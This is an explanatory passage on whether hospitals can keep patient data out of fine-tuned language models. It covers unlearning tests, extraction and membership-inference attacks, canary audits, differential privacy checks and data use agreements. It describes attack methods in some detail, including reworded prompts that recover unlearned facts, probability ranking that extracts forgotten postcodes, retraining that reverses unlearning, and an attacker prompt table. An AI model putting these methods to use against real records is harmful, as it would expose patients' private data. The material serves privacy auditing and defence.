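The most widely reported test of unlearning in late 2026 came from the University of Massachusetts and Microsoft, which publicised it on 30 November in Microsoft Research's *AI models told to forget can still be made to remember* (2026). In the paper itself, Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Truly Forget?*, trained one model, Llama 3.2 3B, on questions and answers about 200 invented authors. They then tried six unlearning methods. Two that worked through the prompt failed ordinary tests as the number of authors to forget increased, so the researchers attacked only the other four:

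- NPO makes the original answers less probable than they were before unlearning.
- SimNPO is a simpler version of NPO.
- AltPO also rewards plausible alternative answers.
- RMU disrupts the model's internal processing of the chosen text.

The attack covered 40 questions about two authors, each in eight styles of prompt. A second model wrote the prompts and revised those that failed. A third scored each reply from 0 to 1 for how much of the original answer it revealed, and anything above 0.2 counted as a recovery. The ordinary test in the table measures how closely the model resembles one that never saw the two authors, with 1 the best score:

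| Method | Ordinary test | Replies counted as recoveries |
|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | not given | 87.5% |
| RMU | 0.765 | 84.3% |
| AltPO | 0.919 | 75.3% |
| SimNPO | 0.999 | 74.7% |
| NPO | 0.919 | 72.8% |

These percentages don't mean that the attacks recovered that share of the facts. A person checked ten replies and disagreed with the automatic decision on three. In one, the model had invented both parents' occupations, yet the reply scored 0.739. Some answers are also easy to guess, such as the birthplace of an author named Al-Kuwaiti. Gupta and colleagues give no recovery rate for a model that was never trained on these authors, so we can't tell how much of the 84.3% reflects memory.

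Some replies show that information survived unlearning. One repeated a long sentence about how an author's parents had influenced his writing, which a model could hardly have guessed. The study is therefore good evidence that a high score on the ordinary test doesn't establish that a model has forgotten the data, but it doesn't reliably show how often unlearning fails.

### Other tests of forgetting

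Whether a model passes an unlearning test can also depend on the language used. After Lizzo and Heck used their own method to make Llama 3 forget invented facts in English, the model passed the ordinary test in English, Spanish and Italian but failed it in Hindi script. Gupta and colleagues found no leaks in Hindi and a leak rate of only 2.95% across seven languages. Their test counted words shared with the original answer, whereas Lizzo and Heck compared the probabilities of right and wrong answers, which can reveal traces that never appear in a reply.

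Low leakage may also mean that the model is broken. *删了聊天记录，大模型就真的忘了吗？* (王, 2026), a Chinese newspaper article, describes a model that answered a question about someone's home city by repeating a single word, and gave the same word when asked about the hair colour in a photograph. A test that only counted leaked facts would have rated this a success. The researchers, at Hefei University of Technology, developed a gentler method that trains a model to answer "I don't know" and discards weight changes that conflict with abilities it should keep. Their leader, Shi Zenglin, acknowledged that such an answer may show only that the model has learned to refuse.

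A model may also infer an unlearned fact from related facts it retains, as *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2025) found with encyclopedic knowledge. For example, a hospital's model could still infer a patient's unlearned HIV diagnosis from their medication.

### When an attacker has the weights

Someone who downloads the hospital's model can run it without the filter. Refusal training and unlearning change the weights, but the recipient can inspect them and train them further.

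Hu and colleagues trained a model on invented details of 400 people, including random postcodes, and then applied unlearning by gradient ascent, with a safeguard for the model's general abilities. When asked for a postcode, the model usually produced nonsense. Yet the researchers recovered up to 97% of the forgotten postcodes from the model's probabilities, because unlearning had made the correct characters so improbable that they stood out. The postcodes were random, so guessing can't explain this result, which makes it stronger evidence than the 84.3% figure.

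Anthropic obtained similar results with hacking knowledge, according to 新智元's *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026). Of 23 models that had undergone unlearning, 14 still gave the right answer the highest probability on most of the questions they had previously answered correctly. In a few models, restoring several dozen of about 460,000 internal units made suppressed answers the top-ranked ones again.

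Further training can also undo unlearning. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) reports that, on three of four models, retraining reversed the most unlearning for the methods that had looked best beforehand. In the most extreme case, two methods had reduced accuracy to near chance, and retraining raised it by 27 and 28 percentage points.

In 2024, Deeb and Roger trained models on some of the forgotten facts and found that this also restored others, to 88% of the original accuracy. A correction to *The case for unlearning that removes information from LLM* states, however, that the attack recovered nothing from a corrected set of random birthdays. Patients' phone numbers are similar to those birthdays, because knowing one reveals nothing about another. But a different attack recovered Hu and colleagues' postcodes, which were also random, so resistance to one attack doesn't show that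 the information is gone. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, concludes that existing tests cannot certify a model against a determined attacker with access to it.

A hospital can't count on later training to erase old records from a model. In an experiment in *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026), facts that a model had learned by repetition but could no longer state kept about 69% of the log-probability they had gained when the model learned them.

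### Retraining without the data

Unlearning only approximates the assurance that retraining gives. If the hospital deletes a patient's summaries and retrains from the original base model, the new weights cannot contain anything learned from those summaries. The patient's details may still be in the base model's pretraining data or in other hospital records, such as a relative's, so the hospital has to search those records for them.

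Hu and colleagues call retraining computationally infeasible at the scale of pretraining. Fine-tuning takes far less computation. Judging by Dufour and Duncan's three-hour run with a small model, the hospital could probably repeat its fine-tuning in hours or days, depending on the model's size. It would need to keep the base model, the training code and the remaining summaries, and to repeat its tests afterwards.

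Developers may be able to avoid full retraining by using copies of the model saved during training to estimate how particular data changed the weights, then reversing that change. University of Maryland's *UMD Team Develops Precise ‘Undo Button’ for AI Memory* presents this as less damaging than other unlearning methods. But when full retraining takes only a few days, the hospital has little reason to accept an estimate.

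Retraining doesn't affect copies of the old model that others have downloaded. Anyone with both versions can also compare them, and text that only the old one predicts well may come from the deleted records. *Machine Unlearning Doesn’t Do What You Think* warns of a mismatch between what unlearning does technically and what people expect it to achieve in law and policy. A hospital that has only applied unlearning should not tell a patient that it has deleted their data from the model.

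### Protecting against accidents

Most people who use a hospital's model will be staff writing letters or summarising admissions, so the most likely disclosure is an accident, such as another patient's phone number appearing in a draft letter. A filter can catch this by checking drafts against a list of patients' numbers, provided it ignores spaces and punctuation. The hospital already holds the list, so using it on the hospital's own secure computers adds little risk.

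Passage filters also seem to interfere little with ordinary use. GitHub finds matches to public code in fewer than 1% of Copilot's suggestions, and Ippolito and colleagues found that their filter didn't reduce performance on other tasks. Refusals can stop a curious employee who asks once about a colleague, but not one who keeps rephrasing the question.

Filters are also quick to change. If a nurse reports that the model has revealed a patient's address, the hospital can block that address within minutes and retrain later. It can also log what the filter blocks to learn which patients' details the model has memorized. The log needs the same protection as the patient records.

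## Testing a model before release

A hospital cannot tell from a model's weights whether de-identification, differential privacy or unlearning has worked, so it has to test the model by attacking it before release. The most informative tests require the hospital to prepare before training, by adding invented secrets to the training data and leaving out a group of real patients.

### Deciding what counts as a leak

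The hospital should begin by listing the disclosures that would harm its patients, such as a phone number, a long passage from a summary, or a named person's HIV diagnosis in any wording. If it trains a separate model on records from its psychiatric ward, the list should also include the fact that a person's records were in the training data. The usual prefix and suffix test would catch the long passage but miss a reworded diagnosis.

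The hospital also needs a comparison group, as in the family-practice experiment. Before training, it should pick perhaps 3,000 patients at random and leave all their summaries out of the training data. It should also run the same prompts on the original base model, to account for common names guessed by chance.

The prompts should contain what a real attacker would know:

| Attacker | Knowledge | Prompt to try |
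|---|---|---|
| Stranger | The layout of a discharge summary | Blank headings, with many attempts |
| Neighbour | Name, age, month of an operation | A request for that person's diagnosis or medication |
| Billing clerk | Name, birth date, admission date, doctor | A summary header with those details filled in |
| Past recipient of redacted records | The whole summary except the identifiers | The text before each gap, with candidates ranked by fit |

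In the family-practice experiment, leakage appeared when the prompt included appointment details, so a test that used only the stranger's prompts would have missed it.

### Planting canaries

Real secrets are awkward to test with because nobody knows how guessable they are. A canary avoids this problem because the tester picks it at random from a known set of possible values. *The Secret Sharer* (Carlini, Liu and colleagues, 2018) introduced a measure called exposure that makes use of this known set.

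Suppose the hospital adds a summary for an invented patient with the random record number 482913. After training, it computes the probability that the model gives to each of the million possible six-digit numbers in that position, and ranks them from most to least likely. Then

exposure = log₂(number of possible values) − log₂(rank of the real one)

A planted number that ranks first has an exposure of about 20, the maximum. If it ranks 1,000th, its exposure is about 10, and an attacker who guesses in the model's order would find it on the 1,000th try instead of after about 500,000 tries. A number the model hasn't memorized typically has an exposure of about 1. When there are too many possible values to rank, the tester can estimate exposure from a random sample.

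Exposure can reveal a secret that ordinary prompting misses. Carlini and colleagues added the sentence "The random number is 281265017" to a collection of financial news and trained a small model on it. Of a billion possible numbers, the model gave this one the highest probability. Yet after "The random number is", its most likely next digit was 0, so a user who took the most likely digit each time would not have found the secret. A more thorough search did find such secrets. For canaries of this size, it succeeded whenever the estimated exposure was above 33 and never when it was below 31. (Estimates can exceed the true maximum of about 30 because they come from a fitted curve.)

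*The Secret Sharer* tested Smart Compose, Google's email-completion feature, by adding made-up secrets called canaries to the training data and measuring how strongly the model memorized them. The paper recommends running this test with exactly the settings planned for the final model. Two models in the paper had nearly the same accuracy but memorized a canary to very different degrees.

### Canaries that are too easy to forget

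A poor choice of canary can make a leaky model look safe. Mitchell, Andrew and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing*, compared several kinds of canary by fine-tuning Google's Gemma 3 models on the Enron emails. For each kind, they made 6,000 canaries, put half in the training data and kept the other half for comparison. Their own canaries were emails written by a language model at a high temperature, a setting that makes it choose unlikely words more often. These emails range from ordinary office messages with odd details to near gibberish.

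To test extraction, the researchers gave the model 50 tokens of a canary and checked the next 10, allowing up to five edits. They counted the canaries the model completed and subtracted the number of unseen canaries it completed equally well. Moderately unusual emails gave the strongest results. Random token strings were often harder for the model to learn because the researchers used LoRA, which limits how much a model can absorb.

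The difference mattered most in a run with a tiny amount of differential privacy noise, too little for any meaningful guarantee. The researchers set their warning level at an attack that detects 75% of the planted canaries while wrongly flagging 25% of those not planted. Only the high-temperature emails showed leakage above that level, so a developer who tested with any of the older kinds of canary would have had no warning.

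The hospital should therefore plant whole invented summaries with unusual details, not just random numbers in a fixed sentence. It could invent 600 patients and toss a coin to decide whether to include each one. Some should have one summary and others twelve, to match its real patients. Mitchell and colleagues recommend planting canaries in the final training run, so the test applies to the model people will use. Their canaries made up 6.4% of the training data in the main experiments, but they suggest using fewer in practice. The invented patients also need medically sensible histories, since the model will learn from them.

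If the hospital plans to release artificial summaries instead of the model, it can test those too. Mitchell and colleagues trained a second model on 100,000 emails that the first had generated, then checked the second model for traces of the original canaries. They recovered parts of some canaries, although withholding the first model gave substantial protection.

### Membership inference as a test

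*Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) explains that membership tests based on loss alone produce many false alarms because some text is easy for any model to predict. Stronger attacks therefore use reference models, some trained with the record in question and some without it, and check which group the tested model resembles.

Running this attack on large models takes a very large amount of computing. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, trained more than 4,000 reference models with up to 1 billion weights. Even so, the attack scored below 0.7, where 0.5 is guessing, on models trained in the usual way, with one pass over a large collection. Some earlier studies had reported about 0.8, but they compared training text with text written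 later, and the content alone can distinguish the two. The hospital should choose its left-out patients from the same years as the rest to avoid this mistake.

These modest scores shouldn't reassure a hospital that fine-tunes a model. When Hayes and colleagues trained a small model with two passes over half the data instead of one pass over all of it, the score rose from 0.62 to 0.74. An attacker can also compare a fine-tuned model with the open-weight original, which anyone can download. Ilić, Cvejoski and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Signature of Memorization in Autoregressive Language Models*, trained a small program to identify training texts from the differences between the two models' predictions. On models of the usual design that were new to the program, it scored 0.908. It detected 37.5% of the training texts while wrongly flagging 1% of other texts.

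An attacker can trust such a result more when a larger share of the candidate texts was in the training data. At those rates, 97% of flagged texts would have been in the training data if half the candidates were, but only 27% if one in a hundred were. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026) found a similar drop for a leading attack on models trained to avoid overfitting, and concluded that the attack is better at ranking records by risk than at identifying which ones were in the training data.

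Such a ranking can't replace extraction tests. Hayes and colleagues found no correlation between how detectable a passage was and how easily it could be extracted. A high membership score on a fair comparison proves that the model retains a trace of its training records, but not that anyone can extract the records themselves.

### Telling a real secret from a guess

An attacker who extracts a phone number still has to decide whether it is real. In *On the Effectiveness of Membership Inference in Targeted Data Extraction* (December 2025), Al Sahili, Chehab and Tajeddine tested whether membership inference helps with that decision. They used 1,000 passages that each appeared once in the Pile and that the test set's makers had chosen as fairly easy to extract. GPT-Neo 1.3B generated 20 possible continuations for each passage.

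Choosing the most probable continuation gave the right one for 50.8% of passages, and the best of ten more elaborate membership methods gave it for 51.0%. The methods were more useful for judging whether the chosen continuation was correct. Probability alone scored 0.83 at this, and the researchers' own method scored 0.88. At a threshold that accepted 5% of the wrong answers, that method accepted 41% of the right ones.

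They then fine-tuned two small models on Enron emails, with three passes over the data, and prompted them with the text before each phone number:

| Times the email appears in the data | Llama 3.2 1B | Qwen2.5 1.5B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33.5% | 44.8% |
| 2 | 37.6% | 60.8% |
| 5 | 73.6% | 94.4% |

These rates are far above those for most of the single-copy canaries that Noor and colleagues planted. This may be partly because the Enron emails have been public for years, so some of the numbers could have been in the models' pretraining data, and partly because a sender's number may recur in other emails. Neither explanation applies to an invented number. Still, the probability the model assigned to each number separated right numbers from wrong ones with a score of about 0.91. The results from Al Sahili and colleagues are therefore a good reason for the hospital not to dismiss leaks by assuming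 that outsiders couldn't tell them from details the model made up.

### Auditing a differential privacy guarantee

If the hospital trains with differential privacy, it can use canaries to check the published epsilon. According to *Let's Ask Gauss* (2026), the purpose of such audits is to find out whether a program provides the privacy guaranteed in theory. A batching mismatch like the one Google corrected for VaultGemma can make the guarantee false without any visible error.

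An epsilon limits how well any membership attack can do, so a successful attack implies a minimum epsilon. Leaving out delta and sampling error, *ContextLeak* (2025) gives it as the larger of

ln(true positive rate / false positive rate) and ln((1 − false positive rate) / (1 − true positive rate))

An attack that detects 37.5% of members and wrongly flags 1% of non-members implies an epsilon of at least ln(37.5), or about 3.6. This result would contradict a developer's promise that epsilon is at most 2.

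Early audits trained the model hundreds or thousands of times to measure these rates. *Privacy Auditing with One (1) Training Run* (2023) showed how to do it once:

1. Toss a coin for each canary to decide whether to include it.
2. Train the model and give every canary a membership score.
3. Guess that those with the highest scores were included and those with the lowest were not, and skip the rest.
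4. Count the correct guesses and find the largest epsilon that is too small to explain them.

With an epsilon of 2 and a negligible delta, each guess has at most an 88% chance of being right. If the tester gets 98 of 100 guesses right, the promised epsilon is almost certainly false, because the chance of getting at least that many right if it were true is less than 1 in 1,000.

Passing an audit proves much less than failing one. *UniAud* (2025) reports that for models with a stated epsilon of 4, good audits can show only that the true value is at least about 1.3 when they use the model's outputs, or about 2.2 when they also have access to its internals. The true value could lie anywhere between the audit's minimum and the stated 4, or above 4 if the code is faulty. *Optimizing Canaries for Privacy Auditing with Metagradient Descent* (2025) found that better canaries can raise the minimum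 several times over, so a low figure may reflect a weak audit. To test a promise of protection for each patient, a hospital must also include or leave out all of an invented patient's summaries together, because choosing at random for each summary would test only whether individual summaries are protected.

### Two audits of health record models

Two audits tried to distinguish recall of a specific patient's data from ordinary medical inference in models trained on MIMIC-IV, a later version of the MIMIC hospital records. Both models processed sequences of codes for diagnoses, drugs and test results instead of written notes.

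Tonekaboni and colleagues ran six tests on a model called EHRMamba2:

| Test | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Reproducing a history | Give part of a record and compare the continuation with the real one | Closer with more context, but the best matches were routine, mostly normal lab results |
| Sensitive diagnoses | Remove directly related codes and see whether the model predicts the diagnosis | No predictions from age alone; more as the prompt grew |
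| Probing | Train a second program to read diagnoses from the model's internal representation of a patient | Close to guessing |
| Membership | Compare scores for training patients and others | No significant difference |
| Changed details | Alter the patient's age and repeat the prompt | Similar predictions at nearby ages in the two main examples |
| Vulnerable groups | Repeat the tests for rare diagnoses and for patients aged 85 or over | Two rare diagnoses needed a closer look; no memorized cases among the oldest |

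Given the first 50 codes of each record, the model flagged 202 patients as having one of several mental health conditions and was right about 72% of them. It may have inferred these conditions rather than memorized them, since 50 codes contain many clues. Changing details in a record helps to distinguish the two. If the model predicts hepatitis C for a man of 52 but not for an otherwise identical man of 51 or 53, it has probably memorized a particular patient's record. A prediction that changes gradually with age probably reflects a pattern in the population.

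The researchers checked this method on a model they built to memorize. The model produced a rare code every time when given the memorized opening, and about 2.5% of the time when they changed the first digit. Real memorization may be less clear-cut. A model could recognize a patient from the rest of the record despite the altered age, and the test would then wrongly suggest that the model had learned a general pattern.

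In *Constructing and Validating Memorisation Audits for EHR Foundation Models*, Stibbe, Placidi and colleagues (2026) trained a model with about 50 million weights on the records of 228,508 patients. Throughout, they compared these patients with others left out of training. When the model continued long records, it reproduced at most 0.7 percentage points more of the codes for training patients than for left-out patients. They also gave it just enough of a patient's history to be unique, and counted how often it then produced a depression diagnosis that the patient really had.

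For the clearest test, they trained a second model on the same records, with a random label, A or B, at the end of each one. No medical knowledge can predict a random label, so the model can recover it only by remembering the patient. At the point of lowest validation loss, the results were:

| Test | Training patients | Left-out patients |
|---|---|---|
| Continuations that disclose depression | 16.4% | 16.8% |
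| Score for recovering the random label | 0.549 | 0.500 |
| The same score for a model overfitted to 1,000 patients | 1.000 | 0.500 |

The large model had memorized something about its patients as a group, but very little about any individual patient. It gave a probability above 75% to the correct label for only one patient, and to the wrong label for one other. The overfitted model was a positive control, a case where the leak is known to exist. Its perfect score shows that the label test can detect strong memorization, which makes the large model's weak result more convincing.

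The depression result is less conclusive. With this number of patients, the test could have missed an excess of up to 1.6 percentage points. In about a third of the records, the diagnosis first appeared after the 1,000th code, possibly beyond the point where the model stopped writing. Stibbe and colleagues also acknowledge that recovering a label doesn't show that anyone can extract a medical fact. The hospital can copy their methods but can't rely on their findings, because its model would have many times more weights and would train on free text.

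### What finding nothing proves

Suppose a tester samples n passages at random and finds no leaks. The highest leak rate p that is still compatible with this result, at 95% confidence, satisfies

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives the rule of three, p ≈ 3/n

When a test of 1 million passages finds no memorization, the upper limit on the memorization rate is 3 per million. Google's test of VaultGemma was about this size and found none, but the model's 13 trillion training tokens contain 130 billion passages of 100 tokens, so a rate of 3 per million would mean about 390,000 memorized passages. The true number may be zero, and differential privacy gives a separate reason to expect few, but the sample alone can't establish either.

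The calculation assumes that every passage was equally likely to enter the sample, that the draws were independent, and that the test detects every leak. The limit also applies only to the prompts tried. If the tester prompted the model once with each passage's first 50 tokens, the limit does not cover a second attempt, a different prompt or an attack on the weights.

The hospital's 130 million tokens make only 1.3 million such passages, so unlike Google, it can test them all and avoid sampling error. It can also test every patient, at least with the most important prompts.

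A random sample of patients can also miss leaks in a small group. If 500 of the 60,000 patients have a dozen or more admissions, a sample of 3,000 will include about 25 of them. Even if the test finds no leaks among those 25, the rate in the group could still be 11%, or about 55 exposed patients, although the limit for all patients is 0.1%. The hospital should therefore test every patient with many admissions, a rare diagnosis or a place on a sensitive ward.

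Canaries have the same limitation. If the hospital plants one summary for each of 100 invented patients and extracts none of them, up to 3% of similar patients could still be extractable. Mitchell and colleagues call a clean audit "a necessary but often insufficient condition" for considering a model private, and recommend also using formal methods such as DP-SGD.

### What a test report should contain

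A custodian who reads that a model "passed privacy testing" can't tell what anyone tried. For the hospital's model, a report that another expert could check would give:

- the exact version of the weights, the base model, the number of training passes and the protections used
- each kind of disclosure tested, with the rule for counting a leak
- the prompts for each type of attacker, the number of attempts and the sampling settings
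- the number of canaries, how often each appeared, how many the tester extracted and their exposure
- the same results for the base model and for patients left out of training
- the result of a positive control, such as a model deliberately overfitted to a few hundred invented patients
- results by number of admissions, rare diagnosis and ward, and for the worst-affected patients individually
- upper limits for every result of zero, with their assumptions
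- for differential privacy, the privacy unit, epsilon and delta, and the audit's minimum epsilon
- who ran the tests, and whether they had a stake in the outcome.

A test report should state plainly what the results support, so that a data custodian can weigh the claim. A hospital might write that it prompted the model 100 times for every patient, giving the patient's name, birth date and last admission date, and that the model produced the correct sensitive diagnosis no more often than it did for patients who were not in its training data. The hospital should also state the largest difference in rates between the two groups that the test could have missed.

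The individual results need the same protection as the medical records, because a list of patients whose details surfaced would also disclose private information. The hospital can share totals with outsiders and let an independent reviewer examine the individual results on the hospital's secure computers. If it removes the exposed patients' records and retrains the model, it should repeat the tests with new canaries, since settings adjusted to hide the old ones may not protect other records.

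## What custodians' agreements say about trained models

Tests show what a model disclosed under the attacks someone tried. If the hospital lets a university train on its summaries, disclosure also depends on what the university does with the records and the weights. Custodians control this with a contract called a data use agreement, material transfer agreement or data use certification, which sets the terms on which others may use their data. Its standard clauses suit a file of records, which the recipient can lock away and later delete, better than they suit a model's weights.

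### The standard clauses

UK Biobank's *Material Transfer Agreement* (2022), which applicants cannot negotiate, contains the usual clauses. Each leaves a question open once the recipient has trained a model:

| Clause | What the recipient agrees to | Open question for a trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Use the data only for the approved project | May the model serve other projects? |
| Named users | Limit access to the project's researchers, affiliates and approved contractors | Is someone who only prompts the model a user of the data? |
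| No onward transfer | Give the data to nobody else | Are the weights "the data"? |
| No re-identification | Not identify or contact participants, or try to | May the recipient attack its own model to test it? |
| Security | Protect the data and report incidents and near misses within 24 hours | Is it an incident if the model outputs a record? |
| Withdrawal | Deal promptly with participants who withdraw | Must the recipient retrain the model? |
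| Deletion | Destroy the data when the project ends and confirm this in writing | Must the weights go too? |
| Audit | Accept an inspection after a suspected serious incident, at most once a year | What could an inspector find in the weights? |
| Sanctions | Accept termination, a ban on further access and a report to funders | What does a ban achieve once the weights are public? |

The agreement normally caps the recipient's liability at the fees it paid for access. The cap doesn't apply if the recipient shares the data without permission, identifies a participant or causes a security incident.

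The ban on re-identification can hinder good testing. A careful university would check whether its model's outputs identify real people, but the agreement forbids any attempt to identify participants. A custodian that wants such tests should authorise them in writing and say who may see the results.

UK Biobank reports that by 22 May 2026, 158 participants had confirmed that they were withdrawing after their data was offered for sale in China, and that most chose the option that forbids any further use of their data. The 2022 agreement calls for researchers to handle withdrawal requests "promptly and appropriately" but has no rule for models already trained on the data.

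Most of the other questions depend on how the contract classifies the model's weights. UK Biobank's agreement requires researchers to destroy the data UK Biobank supplied when a project ends, but lets them keep "Results Data", meaning the data and methods behind their findings. Under UK Biobank's guidance on AI, a model's parameters are Results Data, so a researcher who has destroyed the supplied records can lawfully keep a model that has memorized some of them.

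A lawyer could argue otherwise, because the agreement also covers results that "incorporate" supplied data, and that data still belongs to UK Biobank. A model that outputs a participant's record arguably incorporates that record. The terms are stricter for contractors that researchers hire for computing work, who must delete everything they generate as well as the records.

### How custodians classify trained models

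The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) controls access to large collections of genomic data. In March 2025, NIH's *Protecting Human Genomic Data when Developing Generative Artificial Intelligence Tools and Applications* classified generative models trained on this data, including their parameters, as "data derivatives". Researchers may still train such models if NIH has approved that use. They may share the models only with collaborators who are also approved users, and may not keep them after the project closes, though they can apply to renew it.

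This rule is easy to apply because nobody has to judge what the model memorized. For the same reason, it treats a model trained with strong differential privacy the same as one that can reproduce its training data.

UK Biobank's *Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) applications and models* takes the opposite approach and leaves the judgement to the researcher. Researchers may give a trained model to third parties unless it could do any of the following:

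- retrieve participants' records, in whole or in part
- generate equivalent records, whether real or synthetic
- give its users something comparable to a research environment with the records in it.

The second condition, read literally, bars researchers from sharing a model that writes realistic patient records, even if it has memorized nothing, because it generates synthetic records by design. A model that only predicts a patient's risk of heart disease could meet the condition, provided nobody can extract records from it. But UK Biobank's guidance doesn't specify a test that researchers must run, and it also requires them to return the model's parameters so that UK Biobank can offer them to others.

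UK LLC, which holds data from long-running British health studies, lets no model leave its secure data environment. Since May 2026 it has also barred researchers from bringing in pretrained models or weights, so nobody can fine-tune an open-weight model there. UK LLC had accepted requests to bring them in as recently as December 2025, and it expects to relax the import rule as it learns more about the risks.

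Genomics England's *Current ruleset on the subject of trained Machine Learning models* also forbids exporting trained models but lets researchers bring models in after a review. Researchers can train a model inside the environment, apply it to other data there, and take out the test statistics and any outputs that meet the export rules.

Some custodians inspect the model themselves. HIC, a health data service in Dundee, asks researchers in its *Guidance on Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Models in our TRE* to document how they prepared the data and trained the model, so that staff can assess the risk of disclosure before release. DARE UK, a British programme on research data, makes recommendations for such checks in its *Green Paper* (2022). These checks require expertise that many custodians lack. According to DARE UK's *GRAIMATTER developing guidelines for the safe deployment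 of artificial intelligence models*, secure environments have no mature processes for these risks.

PhysioNet distributes the MIMIC hospital records used in several of the experiments on clinical models. Its data use agreement has ten short clauses, which cover purpose, security, sharing and re-identification, but not models, audits or deletion. In its *Guidelines for creating datasets and models from MIMIC* (2024), PhysioNet advises researchers to treat any model derived from the data as sensitive and to share it only on PhysioNet, under the same agreement as the records. Other researchers can then reuse the model, but only after accepting the same duties. The weak point is that this is only guidance, worded as "should", and the signed agreement refers only to "restricted data".

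| Custodian | Who may receive the model | Can the researcher keep it after the project? |
|---|---|---|
| NIH | Collaborators who are approved users | No |
| UK Biobank | Anyone, if the researcher judges that it cannot reproduce or generate records | Yes |
| PhysioNet | Users who accept the source data's agreement | No rule requires deletion |
| UK LLC | Nobody outside the environment | Not outside the environment |

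If any of these four custodians held the hospital's summaries, its rules would not let a university fine-tune an open-weight model on the summaries and publish the weights.

### What has changed since

In its *Request for Information on Responsibly Developing and Sharing Generative Artificial Intelligence Tools* (2025), NIH called its rule a temporary pause and asked which technical protections might allow researchers to keep and share models. The consultation closed in July 2025. That December, NIH (2025) proposed a wider policy on controlled-access data that would specify what kinds of data need access controls and how repositories must protect them. The proposed requirements include no rule for generative models.

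NIH's *Compiled Public Comments on the Request for Information* contains 142 responses to that draft. The American Medical Informatics Association (AMIA, 2026) urged NIH to support AI development inside controlled-access environments. In mid-November 2026, Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a running list of regulatory changes, still listed the draft as under consideration. By then, the temporary pause had lasted more than 19 months.

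The draft's section on imputation servers may show how NIH might eventually allow wider use. These servers fill gaps in a person's genetic data by comparing it with a reference collection that users never see. NIH asked whether approved users should be allowed to run them if they protect the servers against known attacks and a federal agency funds or operates them. A model behind an interface is similar, but NIH has not proposed extending the idea to models.

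NIH's *Update to Standard Language for Developer Terms of Access* (2026) covers people who build tools and infrastructure for its repositories. These developers may not distribute data derivatives and must destroy them when the work ends. NIH can investigate violations, withdraw access and ask a court for an injunction. The terms give altered genetic datasets as examples of derivatives and don't mention models, so a developer has to know about the 2025 notice to realise that model weights count as derivatives.

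UK Biobank closed its research platform in April 2026, and its oversight committee decided to keep it closed until someone checks what researchers take out. Before the closure, researchers could download their results, which UK Biobank defines to include model parameters, without such a check. The committee also ordered a review of the access rules, so the policy of trusting researchers' own judgement may not last.

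UK Biobank's *"Airlock" Output Checking System* (2026) describes software, planned for early 2027, that will automate the checks by looking for participants' records in exported files and rating each export red, amber or green. A weights file contains no readable records, so this search would not find memorized ones. Elsewhere in Britain, the trend is towards keeping data in place. *Our response to new guidance on safeguarding UK human genomic data*, from the health research regulator HRA, welcomes July 2026 guidance in which the government expects major holders of genomic data to use secure data environments.

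### Commercial contracts

When the hospital uses an outside AI service, it needs the vendor to promise not to train on the data it sends. *Contracting for AI Model Training*, a guide from the American law firm Venable, warns that permission to use customer data to "improve", "build" or "enhance" a service can authorise training. The contract should therefore explicitly forbid training, including fine-tuning and the training of any smaller models, such as filters, that the vendor builds for its own purposes.

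Some vendors offer to train a private copy of the model for each customer. Venable considers this less risky than training a model that all customers share, because other customers cannot prompt the private copy. A private copy doesn't protect patients from the hospital's own staff. The contract also has to specify what happens to the copy when the service ends. If the vendor used LoRA, everything the model learned from the summaries is stored in a small set of added weights, which are easy to delete but also easy to copy.

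Many contracts forbid training on customer data but make an exception for "de-identified" or "aggregated" data. Venable points out that de-identified data can still contain confidential information. For a hospital, the exception can remove most of the contract's protection, because once the text meets HIPAA's standard, the law no longer restricts what the vendor does with it, even if the detector missed some identifiers. According to the US health department's guidance, a vendor may de-identify records on a hospital's behalf only if their contract authorises it, so the hospital can refuse. If the hospital agrees, the contract should name the standard, state the recall the vendor must demonstrate, and forbid re-identifying anyone from the text or from any model trained on it.

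The contract needs to ban training as well as set a deadline for deletion, because a deadline alone doesn't prevent training. A vendor that promises to delete prompts within 30 days can train on a prompt on the fifth day and delete it on the thirtieth without breaking its promise, but the model may have memorized the text.

PhysioNet's *Use of MIMIC Data with Large Language Models and Online Services* (2025) requires that outside services retain none of its data. It also tells researchers to check that a service neither trains on the data nor lets staff read it. Even a service that advertises zero retention may keep text in logs or temporary storage, and PhysioNet acknowledges that it cannot verify what vendors do. It strongly recommends running models locally. PhysioNet's older guidance, *Responsible use of MIMIC data with online services like GPT*, listed commercial services with suitable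 terms, but the 2025 guidance recommends none.

Some contracts exist to put a model into the world. Microsoft's *Data Use Agreement for Open AI Model Development* is a template under which the recipient deletes the training data when the agreement ends, after one year by default, and publishes the trained model under an open-source licence with no restrictions on its use. This would suit weather records. For discharge summaries, two of its details are dangerous:

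- The duties to protect the data and not to identify anyone last only while the recipient holds the training data. They end when the recipient deletes it, even if the model has memorized some of it.
- The recipient may disclose any part of the data that becomes public without a breach of the agreement. If a stranger extracts a patient's record from the published model, the recipient could argue that this condition is met, since the agreement required publication.

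In its notes, Microsoft invites the parties to limit publication, add an audit clause or require differential privacy. A hospital that starts from this template would need to make all of these changes and add a deletion clause that covers the model's weights.

### Does the model itself contain personal data?

Data protection law might require deletion of the weights even if the contract doesn't. In Europe, this depends on whether the weights count as personal data, and the authorities have disagreed about that.

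In July 2024, Hamburg's data protection regulator argued in a discussion paper that a large language model stores no personal data. It said the weights hold only mathematical relations between fragments of words, and that extracting a training record may take disproportionate effort. On this view, a patient could demand correction or erasure of a system's inputs and outputs, but not of anything in the model, and using the model would not be unlawful just because its training was.

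The European Data Protection Board took a different view that December in Opinion 28/2024, which applies data protection law to any model from which people can realistically obtain personal data. When a developer has trained on data unlawfully, a regulator can order it to erase that data. If that isn't possible, the regulator can order it to delete the whole dataset or the model, provided this is proportionate.

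The two positions lead to the same result when nobody can extract anything from a model. They differ over models that leak, where the technical evidence favours the Board. Noor and colleagues recovered some of the random phone numbers they had planted in training data, so the weights must have held those numbers in some form. But this doesn't show that every model contains personal data, which is why the Board wants regulators to decide case by case.

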